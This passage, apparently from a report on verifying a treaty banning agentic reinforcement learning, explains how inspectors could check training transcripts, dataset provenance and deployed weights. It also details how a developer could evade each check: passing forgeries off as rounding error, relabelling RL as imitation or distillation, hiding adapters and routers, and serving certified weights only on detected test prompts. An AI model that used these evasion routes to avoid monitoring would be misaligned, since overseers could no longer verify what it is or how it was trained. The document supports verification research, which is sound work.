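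The replies mostly concern the tolerance. In *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023), Baluta and colleagues gave conditions under which no other set of data could have produced a given step exactly. An inspector can check these conditions efficiently on a real checkpoint, and every checkpoint they sampled met them, including some that the earlier methods had classed as forgeable. The results differ because the earlier work accepted an approximate match, while Baluta and colleagues required an exact one. The difference matters because small errors grow over a run, as they did for Jia and colleagues.

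An inspector who insists on an exact match will sometimes reject honest developers. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, got zero error when they repeated training on the same hardware and software with deterministic settings. With a different type of GPU, the error in one test was about 10⁻⁶. An inspector who set the tolerance at 10⁻⁸, because errors on their own machine were no larger, would have rejected that honest record.

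Existing forgeries were usually too far off to pass as this kind of noise. When a forger replaced every example in a batch, the error was at least 10,000 times the largest error from an honest re-run at two common levels of numerical precision, and about 100 times as large at a third, coarser level. When the forger replaced only one example out of 100, results varied widely, and at the coarser precision some forgeries were no further off than an honest re-run. All four models tested were tiny, the largest with under 6 million weights.

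Better forgeries may exist. Suliman and colleagues proved that, for simple networks, a batch of one example has no exact substitute, but larger batches can have infinitely many if the inputs can be any numbers. Real images have whole-number pixel values, and the researchers know of no efficient way to find a substitute that meets this restriction. They conjecture that finding one is impractical, but have not proved this.

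Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, estimated how rare suitable substitutes are. If a substitute's gradient has to match the original to within ε, the volume of data that would work shrinks roughly as

ε^((d − r)/2)

where d is the number of dimensions of a data item and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. With ε = 0.01 and d − r = 100, this is 10⁻¹⁰⁰, up to a constant factor. A forger searches deliberately, so rarity alone doesn't prevent forgery. But Dixit and colleagues argue that a forger would have to use very unusual data, and that an inspector could look for such data with statistical tests.

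On present evidence, a developer would struggle to replace large parts of a log but may be able to hide a few typical items if the tolerance is loose. Large language models are harder for an inspector to check because developers usually train them in low precision with very large batches, and the inspector may not have identical hardware. The bit-exact training that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose would remove the tolerance, so a developer could no longer pass off a forgery as rounding error.

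### A log offered as proof that nobody used reinforcement learning

To prove that a model never went through reinforcement learning, a developer might offer a log in which every step is ordinary training on text. This argument has the same form as the company's claim that it never used somebody's photograph, so the objection by Thudi and colleagues applies. The log shows only that the developer could have reached W without reinforcement learning, not that it did.

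A developer disguising a phase of agentic reinforcement learning as training on unrelated text has a harder job, in two respects, than the company hiding a photograph. The company changes one item in each of a few batches, while the developer would have to replace entire batches over thousands of steps, the case where Suliman and colleagues found the largest errors. The theoretical result that large batches can replace one another also assumes that both datasets are samples from the same source, and rollouts full of tool calls and error messages look very different from encyclopedia articles.

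But the developer may not need substitutes at all. Suppose a model makes n attempts at a task, y₁ to yₙ, with rewards r₁ to rₙ. In its simplest form, reinforcement learning uses the loss

L = −(1/n) · Σ rᵢ · log p(yᵢ)

where p(yᵢ) is the probability that the model assigns to attempt yᵢ. If success earns 1 and failure earns 0, the failed attempts drop out of the sum. What remains is, apart from a constant factor, the usual loss for training a model to imitate the successful attempts as if they were any other text. The developer could describe the same step as reinforcement learning or as imitation, and the weights would move in the same direction either way. With the step size adjusted to match, a re-run would pass under both descriptions with no error beyond ordinary rounding.

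The unforgeability results don't help with this, because the developer declared the true data and misdescribed only its source. More elaborate methods also make failed attempts less likely, which plain imitation doesn't, so the two descriptions don't always match. When they do, the inspector needs to know who wrote the texts and when.

*Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about logs of reinforcement learning itself. Its log is a chain of hashes covering every action and every update, and a checker can regenerate the recorded events exactly. This establishes that nobody altered the log later and that the events are reproducible, but not that the training procedure named in the log produced them.

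Early commitments can supply some of the missing evidence. Shavit suggests that developers commit to their settings and data at the start of a run, with the chips logging the hash so that its date is reliable. If a developer committed to every training text before the first step, no later checkpoint of that run can have written any of them, so the model can't have learned from attempts it made during the run. This is evidence against reinforcement learning within the run, and it rests on the date of the commitment rather than on any property of the weights. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* treats the more general task of verifying that a developer did not use a given dataset as unsolved.

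The commitment does not cover what happened before the run. Another model trained with reinforcement learning may have produced the training texts, and the starting weights may also have come from such a model.

### Where the starting weights came from

A transcript covers only the steps between its first weights and its last. If the first weights come from an already trained model, the transcript proves nothing about that earlier training. A developer could train a model with agentic reinforcement learning, start the transcript from the resulting weights, and document a week of harmless training on customer emails, and every segment would pass verification.

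Better proofs of the documented steps don't change this. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), the developer commits to the starting weights, and a cryptographic proof for each step links the hash of the state before it to the hash of the state after it. The re-runs in *OVIG* (2026) are also anchored to a declared initial checkpoint. Both methods can show an unbroken series of steps from the starting point, but the starting point is only declared.

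Shavit raises a related problem, in which a developer reports one long run as several short ones, each supposedly starting where the last one ended, which could keep every run below a legal limit. Shavit proposes requiring every run to begin with weights that a known generator produces from a short seed. The inspector can then run the generator and compare its output with the reported starting weights, which is a much stronger check than testing whether the weights look random. A 256-bit seed can produce at most 2²⁵⁶ different sets of starting weights, while a model with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each has 2^112,000,000,000 possible states. There is therefore practically no chance that a trained model would match the output of any seed.

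Taken literally, the rule would stop developers from building on existing models. The alternative is to accept a chain of transcripts that leads back to a seed. The hash of the weights at the end of one transcript must equal the hash at the start of the next.

Consider a customer-service model, W₃, with three stages of training behind it:

| Link | Training | Record | What the inspector can establish |
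|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Company A trains a general language model, W₁, from an agreed seed | Complete | The declared steps lead from random weights to W₁ |
| 2 | Company B turns W₁ into a programming assistant, W₂ | None | W₁ and W₂ are different |
| 3 | The developer trains W₂ on customer conversations and gets W₃ | Complete | The declared steps lead from W₂ to W₃ |

The inspector re-runs every segment of links 1 and 3, and they all pass. But the hash of W₂, the weights at the start of link 3, doesn't match the hash of W₁, the weights at the end of link 1. Either somebody changed the weights in between, or W₂ doesn't descend from W₁. If the inspector compares the two files, a small distance between them would be good evidence that company B started from W₁, because independently trained models usually end up far apart. It wouldn't show what company B did next. The company could have trained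 the model on programming textbooks or rewarded it for millions of attempts at programming tasks.

Link 2 may have used only a small part of the total computation, but it limits what the inspector can conclude about the whole chain. Suppose the inspector is 99% sure that link 1 contains no agentic reinforcement learning and equally sure of link 3. For link 2 there is only company B's general reputation, which the inspector thinks is worth 70%. If these judgements are independent, the probability that the whole history is clean is

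0.99 × 0.70 × 0.99 ≈ 0.69

Perfect certainty about links 1 and 3 would raise this only to 0.70.

Company B might find its old files and reconstruct a record. The inspector could re-run the training from that record, but without a commitment made at the time of the original training, a pass would again show only that W₂ could have been produced that way. The developer could also go back to W₁, repeat the second stage with a proper record, and then repeat the third. That would produce a new model with a complete history, but it wouldn't fill the gap in the history of W₃.

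Many models that exist when an agreement takes effect will have gaps of this sort, since their developers had no reason to keep inspectable records. Negotiators would have to decide whether to accept some of those models as starting points despite their unknown past or require everyone to start again from random weights.

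## Reading a true transcript for reinforcement learning

Suppose the inspector has established that one model's transcript is genuine and goes back to a seed, and that segment 740 of 1,000 took the weights from one checkpoint to the next exactly as declared. The inspector still has to examine segment 740 and decide whether the agreement permits the training done there.

### What reinforcement learning leaves in a record

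In ordinary training on text, a segment contains documents and a loss that falls as the model gets better at predicting them. A reinforcement learning segment usually contains much more. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it trained its R1 models, gives a good idea of what an inspector would find. To train a model called R1-Zero, DeepSeek's software picked 32 questions at each step and had the model answer each one 16 times. A program gave every answer one reward for being correct and another for following the required format. The software then turned the rewards into "advantages", which measure how each answer compared with the other answers to the same question:

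Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r₁₆)) / std(r₁, …, r₁₆)

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i, and std is the standard deviation. The loss made answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. It also penalised the model for drifting too far from a reference copy of itself, which the software replaced every 400 steps. The model generated 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps.

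A complete transcript of a reinforcement learning run would contain the questions, answers, rewards, advantages and loss, and the successive versions of the model (called policies) that wrote the answers. An agent's transcript has more structure. *Agent-R1* (2025), a framework for training agents, represents a rollout, or one attempt at a task, as a series of steps, each recording the environment's feedback and whether the attempt has ended.

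Some of these items can be missing even though reinforcement learning took place. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, trained models without a program to grade the answers. The model writes out its reasoning, the software attaches the known correct answer, and the reward is the probability that the model assigns to that answer. An inspector would therefore find no grader in the record.

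Conversely, supervised training data can resemble reinforcement learning data. The advertising agents in *A Pinch of SFT, A Dash of RL* (2026) first learned to imitate examples through supervised training. These examples alternate between reasoning, tool calls and tool responses, much as rollouts do, but the loss contains no rewards.

### Where an agreement could draw its line

Not all reinforcement learning produces agents. In preference training, the model gives one answer, and a second model, trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, scores it. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of a request to explain opportunity cost, where the score has to reflect qualities such as clarity because no single answer is correct. Training on checkable answers replaces the second model with a program. If the question asks for the sum of all primes below 20,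 the program checks the answer for 77 and gives a reward of 1 if it is there and 0 if it isn't. In multi-step training with tools, the model acts, gets a result and acts again, perhaps dozens of times, before it succeeds or fails.

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, define the agentic kind partly by the number of steps. When an attempt ends after one response, training maximises the expected reward for that response. For an agent, it maximises the expected total over the whole attempt:

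E[ Σₜ γᵗ · R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

where sₜ is the state of the world at step t, aₜ is the model's action, R is the reward, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Zhang and colleagues put checkable answers on the one-step side, together with preference training. By this test, R1-Zero's training was not agentic, even though a single answer could run to 65,536 tokens and the model learned to check its own work and try other approaches along the way.

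A ban could stop at several points:

| Training the agreement forbids | Who bears the cost | Reinforcement learning that stays legal |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-step training with tools | Developers of agents for programming, research and computer use | Checkable answers and preference training |
| The above, plus training on checkable answers | Also developers of one-turn systems for mathematics, science and programming | Preference training |
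| All reinforcement learning | Also most chatbot developers, including those who use rewards to make models safer | None |

The narrowest ban fits a tool-only agreement best, because a model that answers one mathematics question and stops is a tool in the ordinary sense. The broadest ban would be the easiest to apply, since nobody would have to count steps, but it would rule out some safety training. DeepSeek's safety training, for instance, used a reward model trained on responses to 106,000 prompts, each labelled safe or unsafe.

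The narrow ban needs a definition of a step. A chatbot that learns to call a calculator before it replies takes two steps. Negotiators could exempt tool calls that only fetch information, which Zhang and colleagues distinguish from actions that change the environment. That would spare developers of simple search assistants, but it might also exempt a research agent that works for days and only reads. A limit on the number of actions per attempt would cover that agent, but the treaty would then contain an arbitrary number. A developer could also cross the boundary easily. *DeepSeek-R1* notes that the model could not use search engines or calculators, but that building a training environment for tools would not be hard.

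### Why the update rule doesn't settle the matter

Whichever updates the rules forbid, the inspector has to recognise them. The simplest reinforcement learning update can look like imitation of the successful attempts, and a short derivation shows how far the two overlap.

Let p(y) be the probability that the model makes attempt y, and let r(y) be 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. The model's success rate is

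ρ = Σ p(y) · r(y)

where the sum runs over all possible attempts. Reinforcement learning tries to raise ρ, so it needs the gradient of ρ with respect to the weights. Since ∇p(y) = p(y) · ∇log p(y),

∇ρ = Σ p(y) · r(y) · ∇log p(y) = E[ r(y) · ∇log p(y) ]

This is the policy gradient. Failed attempts contribute zero to it. Among successful attempts, the share that are attempt y is p(y) · r(y) / ρ, so the same gradient can be written as

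∇ρ = ρ · E[ ∇log p(y) | y succeeded ]

The expectation on the right is the direction in which supervised training on the model's own successful attempts moves the weights. Reinforcement learning moves them in the same direction, with the step scaled by the success rate. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves the identity for attempts with many actions, so it applies to agents as well as to single answers.

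Take a task that the model attempts eight times, succeeding on the third and seventh attempts. Let g₃ and g₇ be the gradients of the log-probability for those two. Reinforcement learning averages over all eight attempts:

(0 + 0 + g₃ + 0 + 0 + 0 + g₇ + 0) / 8 = (g₃ + g₇) / 8

Now suppose somebody deletes the six failures and gives the two successes to a standard fine-tuning program, which averages over the examples it receives:

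(g₃ + g₇) / 2

This is four times as large because the success rate is one quarter. A basic gradient step with a quarter of the learning rate would produce exactly the same weights. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds a method on the second average, which divides by the number of successes instead of attempts, and classes that method as reinforcement learning.

The match is exact only while the model being trained is the one that made the attempts. The first update changes the weights, so the attempts become slightly out of date. Russo explains that further steps on the same attempts are supervised steps towards imitating the old model's successes, not policy-gradient steps for the current one. An inspector can't tell the two methods apart just by whether the attempts are stale, because ordinary reinforcement learning uses stale attempts too. DeepSeek's software generated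 8,192 answers at a time and split them into 16 batches, so after the first batch the model was learning from answers that slightly older weights had produced.

For older data, Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, show that supervised training on filtered attempts still maximises a lower bound on the reinforcement learning objective. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) sets out the derivation. If q(y) is the probability of attempt y under whatever model produced the data, then

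ρ = E_q[ (p(y) / q(y)) · r(y) ] ≥ E_q[ r(y) · log p(y) ] + constant

The inequality holds because u ≥ 1 + log u for every positive u, and here u is the ratio p(y)/q(y). When the two models are identical, u is 1 and both sides are equal. If the new model makes a successful attempt four times as likely as the old one, u is 4 but 1 + log u is only about 2.4. So imitation raises a lower bound on the success rate, and the bound becomes less informative as the model moves away from the source of its data.

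Researchers don't agree on what to call this. Qin and Springenberg call it reinforcement learning in their title. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers robot training, classifies fitting a model to recorded actions as supervised learning, even when the model being trained collected them. If a treaty banned "reinforcement learning" without defining it, a developer could find support in the literature for either reading.

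Imitating successes can also be a weak way to learn. In an example by Russo, a model chooses equally often between two options that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. One round of perfect imitation raises its success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the available improvement. Russo also proves that exact imitation of successes never lowers the success rate, so a developer can keep repeating the process, although progress may stall.

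### What changes when failures count against the model

R1-Zero's training gave failures a negative weight, as many reinforcement learning methods do. In the example with eight attempts, the average reward is 0.25. Subtracting it leaves 0.75 for each success and −0.25 for each failure. Dividing these by the standard deviation, 0.433, gives advantages of about 1.73 and −0.58. The six failures now also affect the model's weights, making it less likely to repeat them.

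A developer can't pass this update off as plain imitation of two texts, because a re-run based on that description would leave out six of the eight gradients and normally end on different model weights. This case is easy for an inspector with a true transcript, since groups of attempts at the same task, with weights that add up to zero, are a strong sign of reinforcement learning. The inspector would still have to read the attempts to see whether they involve several steps, because one-turn training uses the same arithmetic.

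A developer can do without the negative weights, though. Subtracting the average reward mainly makes training less noisy, without changing the expected direction of the policy gradient. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) explains that dropping the failures keeps the model closer to the one that produced the data, which limits how far it can improve before it needs fresh attempts. This makes training more expensive but doesn't prevent it.

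The same paper describes ordinary supervised fine-tuning as the special case of reward-weighted training in which every reward is 1 and the data come from a fixed source that doesn't depend on the model. The inspector may therefore find the same loss in segment 740 whether the developer used human demonstrations or the model's own filtered attempts.

### Learning from another model's attempts

A different model may have written the examples. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a "teacher" model. If the teacher learned its behaviour through reinforcement learning, the student can acquire much of that behaviour without receiving any reward.

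DeepSeek demonstrated this in January 2025. Its researchers assembled about 800,000 examples. Roughly 600,000 were reasoning examples, for which a model that had already been through reinforcement learning made several attempts at each problem and the researchers kept only the correct ones. The other 200,000 covered tasks such as writing and translation. They then trained six smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families on these examples, using supervised training alone. For comparison, they also took a Qwen model with 32 billion weights and trained it directly with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps. *DeepSeek-R1* reports these scores for the two 32-billion-weight models, in percent:

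| Test | Direct reinforcement learning | Supervised training on the teacher's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 |

Current models have long since passed these scores, but the comparison still matters to an inspector. The distilled model did better on all four tests, and its training used no rewards, no graded attempts of its own and no changes to the data along the way. Its developer could have committed to every example before training began. An inspector could correctly conclude from a transcript of that training that the run contained no reinforcement learning.

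Those examples were mostly single answers, but more recent work does the same for agents. Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests whether a model can complete tasks by typing commands into a computer. In *SETA* (2026), reinforcement learning raised the score of Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, from 3.6% to 12%. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) reports that supervised training on more than 254,000 attempts by a teacher model raised the score from 2.5% for Qwen3-8B to 13.0% for Nemotron-Terminal-8B. The difference between the two methods' final scores is within the margin of error of about 2 points.

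Larger students do much better. *Terminal-Universe* (2026) reports that a model with 27 billion weights scored 52.8% on the same test after supervised training on 32,000 filtered examples, up 11.2 points.

It can also be cheap. *SERA* (2026) describes a programming agent that matched the performance of SkyRL, which used reinforcement learning, at one twenty-sixth of the cost. Generating the data and training the model took 40 GPU-days (960 GPU-hours) and cost $2,000. The compute was about a thousandth of the million accelerator-hours in the inspector's undeclared run. A compute threshold low enough to catch training this small would also catch a great deal of university research.

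The best argument for banning reinforcement learning even if distillation remains legal is that imitation has limits. *A Pinch of SFT, A Dash of RL* points out that imitating a teacher can't directly reward successful behaviour that is missing from the teacher's demonstrations. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that progress beyond human intelligence may still require reinforcement learning on a larger scale. If nobody trained new teachers, distillation would mostly spread abilities that existing agents already had. But those abilities would include acting autonomously, which a tool-only agreement is meant to prevent.

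### Tracing the source of each dataset

"No reinforcement learning" is therefore largely a claim about where the training data came from. If the loss in segment 740 contains rewards or negative weights, it may be enough to show that the developer used reinforcement learning, but the loss alone can't rule it out.

The ancestry of the weights isn't enough to identify reinforcement learning either. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of AI research agents, describes two main ways to build supervised training data for such agents: distilling a stronger model, and repeatedly training a model on its own output so that it improves each round. *CUA-Master* (2026) uses a version of the second method for agents that operate computers, before a separate stage of reinforcement learning. After each supervised round, the model produces more attempts, and the software adds the verified ones to the training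 set. The next round restarts from the same base model, not from the latest one.

An inspector reading a transcript of the last supervised round would see one ordinary run from the base model on a fixed dataset. The models from the earlier rounds would have helped produce that dataset, but the final weights would not descend from theirs.

So the inspector needs a history for each dataset, much like the history of the weights. If people wrote the examples, the developer should be able to show who wrote them and when. If a model wrote them, the record should include a hash of the model's weights, the number of attempts it made at each task, and which attempts were kept. That model then needs its own transcript, as does any model that wrote its data, and so on until the trail reaches human text or a gap. Statistical tests can sometimes help to recognise a model's own writing, but they can't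 replace this record.

The discarded attempts are worth asking about. If a developer kept 32,000 successful sessions from a model that succeeded a quarter of the time, the model made about 128,000 attempts. A developer who can't produce the 96,000 failed attempts, or say which computers generated them, has not explained where the dataset came from.

A reliable date can sometimes replace a full history. DeepSeek's researchers wanted to test reinforcement learning on a model that had never been trained on another model's long reasoning. They chose Qwen2-Math-7B because it was released in August 2024, before OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model. An inspector could treat text reliably dated before the first capable agents the same way.

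It is much harder to rule out model-written text in recent web data. *DeepSeek-R1* says that the web pages used to train DeepSeek's base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but that DeepSeek did not add them deliberately. Nobody can trace the author of every page in a collection of 14.8 trillion tokens, so an agreement would have to allow some accidental contamination. But a dataset's size is a poor guide to whether it deserves attention. The 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used for distillation contained about 4.3 billion tokens, which is 0.03% of the number in the base model's training text.

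Negotiators could respond by banning any training on model attempts that were selected because they succeeded, regardless of the loss function or which model made them. That would cover both self-improvement and distillation. It would also burden people the narrower bans don't affect, including university groups and small companies that fine-tune models on synthetic examples. They could comply only if their suppliers kept records. For example, segment 740 might contain 32,000 programming sessions that the developer bought from a data company, which generated them with a commercial model whose training history is secret. The inspector could report that the segment used a supervised loss, but not that the developer's model learned nothing from reinforcement learning.

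## Tying the certified weights to the deployed model

Suppose the inspector has settled every question about segment 740 and certified the final weights, W. The certificate covers a file in storage, but users send their requests over the internet to a program that passes each request to one of many machines. The developer could keep W for inspections and answer users with a copy trained further by agentic reinforcement learning.

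How firmly the inspector can tie the answers to W depends largely on access. An inspector who can examine the serving machines can check which file they loaded, while one with only an ordinary user account has to judge from the answers.

### Comparing the files

The simplest check is to compute the hash of the file on a serving machine and compare it with the hash of W. Reading an 810-gigabyte file at one gigabyte per second takes about 14 minutes. Even if the hashes match, the inspector has to assume that the machine uses the file on its disk to answer requests.

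Honest developers will often fail this check. Many quantize a model before they release it, which means they store each weight with fewer bits. A weight of 0.1234 might become 0.12. At 4 bits per weight instead of 16, the 810-gigabyte file shrinks to about 203 gigabytes, so the model can run on fewer chips. The quantized model behaves much like the original, but its hash is different. Even saving the same numbers in a different order changes the hash.

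The inspector can treat the conversion as one more declared step. If Q is the developer's conversion program, the inspector runs it on W in the trusted cluster and checks that

H(Q(W)) = H(file in use)

This works only if Q gives exactly the same output every time, so the developer has to declare Q's settings and any sample texts Q uses to decide how to round. If only the format changes, the inspector can hash each block of weights separately, in an agreed order.

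*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) notes that companies may prune a model, merge it with another or distill it to save computation. Pruning by a fixed rule could count as a conversion, but distillation trains a new model, which needs its own transcript.

### Hardware attestation

Some chips can produce signed evidence of what they loaded. They have a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the machine's owner can't secretly read or alter. The hardware hashes the software and the model file as they load, then signs the hashes with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The inspector verifies the signature and compares the hashes with the expected values.

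Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, consider this the most robust defence against a provider that secretly substitutes another model. In their tests of a model with 8 billion weights on one H100 chip, the protected system produced 3% fewer tokens per second with 64 simultaneous requests and 15% fewer with one request at a time. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, cite an overhead of about 20% for the same type of chip. They also note that only certain Nvidia chips have this feature, so companies that use other chips, such as Google's, might need a costly redesign.

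Attestation requires the inspector to trust the chip manufacturer instead of the developer. A company renting computing power may accept that, but a government may not want to trust chips from a rival country. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of on-chip verification and warn that states may have to replace insecure chips.

The inspector also has to read the software, because a signed hash of a secret program shows only that the program hasn't changed. That program could load W and then forward users' requests to another machine. To rule this out, the inspector also needs to check that users' encrypted connections end inside the protected area.

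### Re-running sampled answers

An inspector who doesn't trust the chips can re-run a random sample of users' requests on the certified weights in the trusted cluster, using the developer's log of requests and answers. This requires access to W and to the requests, which may be private.

Comparing answers exactly usually fails because of the same rounding differences that complicate checks of training. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which a 235-billion-weight model received the same request 1,000 times and gave 80 different answers, even though the software always chose the most likely next token. Cai and colleagues ran two small models on their own machines and compared them with commercial services running the same models. None of 100 requests gave identical answers.

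Deterministic software can remove much of this variation if the hardware and software stay fixed. Thinking Machines, an AI company, reports that such software added about 5% overhead to its own training runs, and DeepSeek describes the overhead as minimal. But large services often use several types of chip, so inspectors will probably need a method that tolerates small differences.

Karvonen and colleagues developed one that uses the randomness in the answers. To choose the next token, the model gives every candidate token i a score ℓᵢ. The software adds a random number gᵢ, multiplied by a setting T called the temperature, and picks the candidate with the highest total:

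zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T · gᵢ

The random numbers come from a seed. An inspector who knows the seed can generate the same numbers, so any remaining difference must come from the scores. For each token in the developer's answer, the inspector calculates

δ = z(token the inspector would choose) − z(token in the answer)

If the tokens agree, δ is zero. Suppose the inspector's two best candidates have totals of 5.02 and 5.01, and the developer's answer contains the second. Then δ is 0.01, which rounding could easily explain. If the answer contained a token with a total of 2.00, δ would be 3.02, and the inspector would have good reason to suspect another model or different settings.

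In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Karvonen and colleagues could distinguish a model compressed to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly by averaging δ over 300 tokens. Detecting subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. A model can read a finished answer about three to five times as fast as it can write one, so re-running one request in 1,000 would take well under 0.1% of the original computing time. However, the developer has to share its seeds and its exact method of choosing tokens.

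Ong and colleagues check the model's internal calculations instead. After every 32 new tokens, the developer's software takes the 128 largest values in the model's last layer and stores them as a fingerprint of about 258 bytes. This adds 0.26 milliseconds per token. The inspector recomputes the values and counts how many differ substantially in size. Honest runs on different chips and software had at most 28 mismatches out of 128, while a different model produced at least 125. With a limit of 38 mismatches, the method made no mistakes in these tests.

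These fingerprints have also been used in practice. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning on rollouts from computers its developers didn't control. The developers used the fingerprints to check that those computers had run the right model. Checking was up to 100 times as fast as generating the text.

The method has two weaknesses here. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that slight fine-tuning is much harder to detect than a different model, and under a tool-only agreement the likely substitute is a further-trained copy of W. Karvonen and colleagues add that a matching fingerprint proves only that the certified model processed the text, not that it wrote it. A developer could have another model write the answer and then run W over it. Doing the work twice wouldn't save a company money, but a developer hiding an agent might accept the expense. Comparing tokens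 under a known seed makes this substitution much harder, because the other model would have to choose nearly the same tokens as W.

### Cryptographic proofs of an answer

The developer could also give the inspector a zero-knowledge proof that the committed weights produce a given answer. The difficulty is again the amount of computation. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-weight model. A model makes one pass for each new token, so at that rate proving a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days.

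Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, reduce the work by proving only part of the calculation. They divided a run of Llama-2-70B, an older open model from Meta, into 163 pieces. The developer first commits to the values that pass between the pieces, then proves the first piece, the last piece and three others chosen at random. This took 21 minutes. Checking the proof took 46 seconds and did not require access to the weights.

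If a single piece among the other 161 is false, the chance that the sample includes it is 3/161, or 1.9%. Raising the chance of detection to 95% would take 160 independent audits of the same fault. A crude substitution that made every piece false would fail the first audit. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) gives an approximate formula for the same pattern: when the inspector checks a fraction π of the pieces and k of them are false, the chance of detection is 1 − (1 − π)^k.

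Lim and Yong's prototype also doesn't guarantee that the weights stay secret, so it isn't a zero-knowledge proof. It proves the output of a version of the model converted to whole-number arithmetic. In tests, the converted version's most likely next token matched the original's only 85% of the time. To make the proofs apply to users' answers, the developer would have to serve the converted version.

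Guo and colleagues avoid the conversion by having the developer prove how far its scores were from the full-precision model's, and they allow small differences. The auditor sends requests that look like any other user's and later asks for proofs of a random selection. Their prototype slowed the service by only about 1%. But they assume that a dishonest company cheats on at least 10% of requests and wants to save money. They explicitly exclude a company that uses extra computation to serve a different model, as a developer hiding an agent might.

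### Tests through the public interface

An inspector with no help from the developer can still compare the service's answers with those of a trusted copy. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect answers to the same 25 prompts from both and calculate

D = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 · E[k(x, y)]

where x and x′ are answers from the trusted copy, y and y′ are answers from the service, and k counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. If both run the same model, answers from different sources resemble each other as much as answers from one source, and D is close to zero.

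With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for compressed models and watermarked models. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the training data were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 commercial services for less than a dollar each and found that 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of the Llama weights Meta had released.

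Newer tests cost even less. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a model to choose from a short list of numbers, letters or colours. Models pick some options more often than others, and the pattern differs even between models from the same company. With 250 requests per audit, the researchers could reliably tell 16 recent models apart. For the four models whose costs they reported, an audit cost at most five cents and gave the correct verdict more than 99.5% of the time.

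They test resellers, so they can use the developer's official service as the trusted reference. Under a tool-only agreement, the inspector is testing the official service itself, and so needs reference answers from the certified weights in the trusted cluster. The test therefore isn't entirely independent of the developer.

A failed test doesn't prove that the developer switched models. When Miao and colleagues added simple instructions, such as a request to answer in lower case, the audit flagged DeepSeek Flash at least 99% of the time even though the model hadn't changed. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) compared companies that served the same open model and could tell 14 of 15 pairs apart because the companies used different precision and software.

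A pass is also weak evidence. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial AI services, warns that a pass on the test by Gao and colleagues does not certify honest service, because it covers only the sampled prompts. Cai and colleagues found that when a compressed model gave 20% of the answers, the test detected this only about 5% of the time, no more often than it would flag an honest service. A developer might also recognise the test prompts and send only those to W.

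### What else the inspector has to bind

The weights are only part of what users deal with. The developer can change how the system behaves by adding other components, most of which leave the file W untouched:

| Component | What it can change | What the inspector needs |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter, a small set of extra trained weights | The model's abilities and habits | Its hash and its own training transcript |
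| System prompt, the developer's standing instructions | The model's goals, role and style | The exact text for each sampled request |
| Tool access | What the model can do outside the conversation | A list of tools and permissions |
| Memory | What carries over from one session to the next | The stored text the model received |
| Router, a program that assigns requests to models | Which model answers | The routing rules and the hash of every available model |
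| Learning after release | The weights themselves | A new hash and transcript for every update |

Adapters matter most for a ban on reinforcement learning. A developer could train only an adapter on rollouts and leave the base weights unchanged, so the hash of W would still match. An adapter can be a very small file, and an inspector who looks only at the large file of base weights would miss it.

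Training after release can also be reinforcement learning that the agreement prohibits. If the developer adjusts the weights to produce more of the answers that users rate highly, the ratings act as rewards. Even an update that the agreement allows produces a new weights file that the old certificate doesn't cover.

Re-runs can reveal some undeclared components. Ong and colleagues secretly added instructions to users' requests, including a short one telling the model to praise tacos. This produced at least 67 mismatches, above the limit of 38, so an inspector who re-ran the requests without those instructions would know that something was missing. But an adapter that the developer loads for only a few customers doesn't affect anyone else's answers, so the inspector would have to sample an answer given to one of those customers. Lim and Yong also propose registering less obvious items, such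 as the software version and the program that splits text into tokens.

### A certified model inside an agent

Even if every component is declared, users may still get an agent. An agent scaffold is an ordinary program that calls a model repeatedly. It gives the model a goal, prompts it for the next action, carries out that action with a tool, and includes the result in the next prompt. This lets a model that answers one question at a time pursue a goal for hours.

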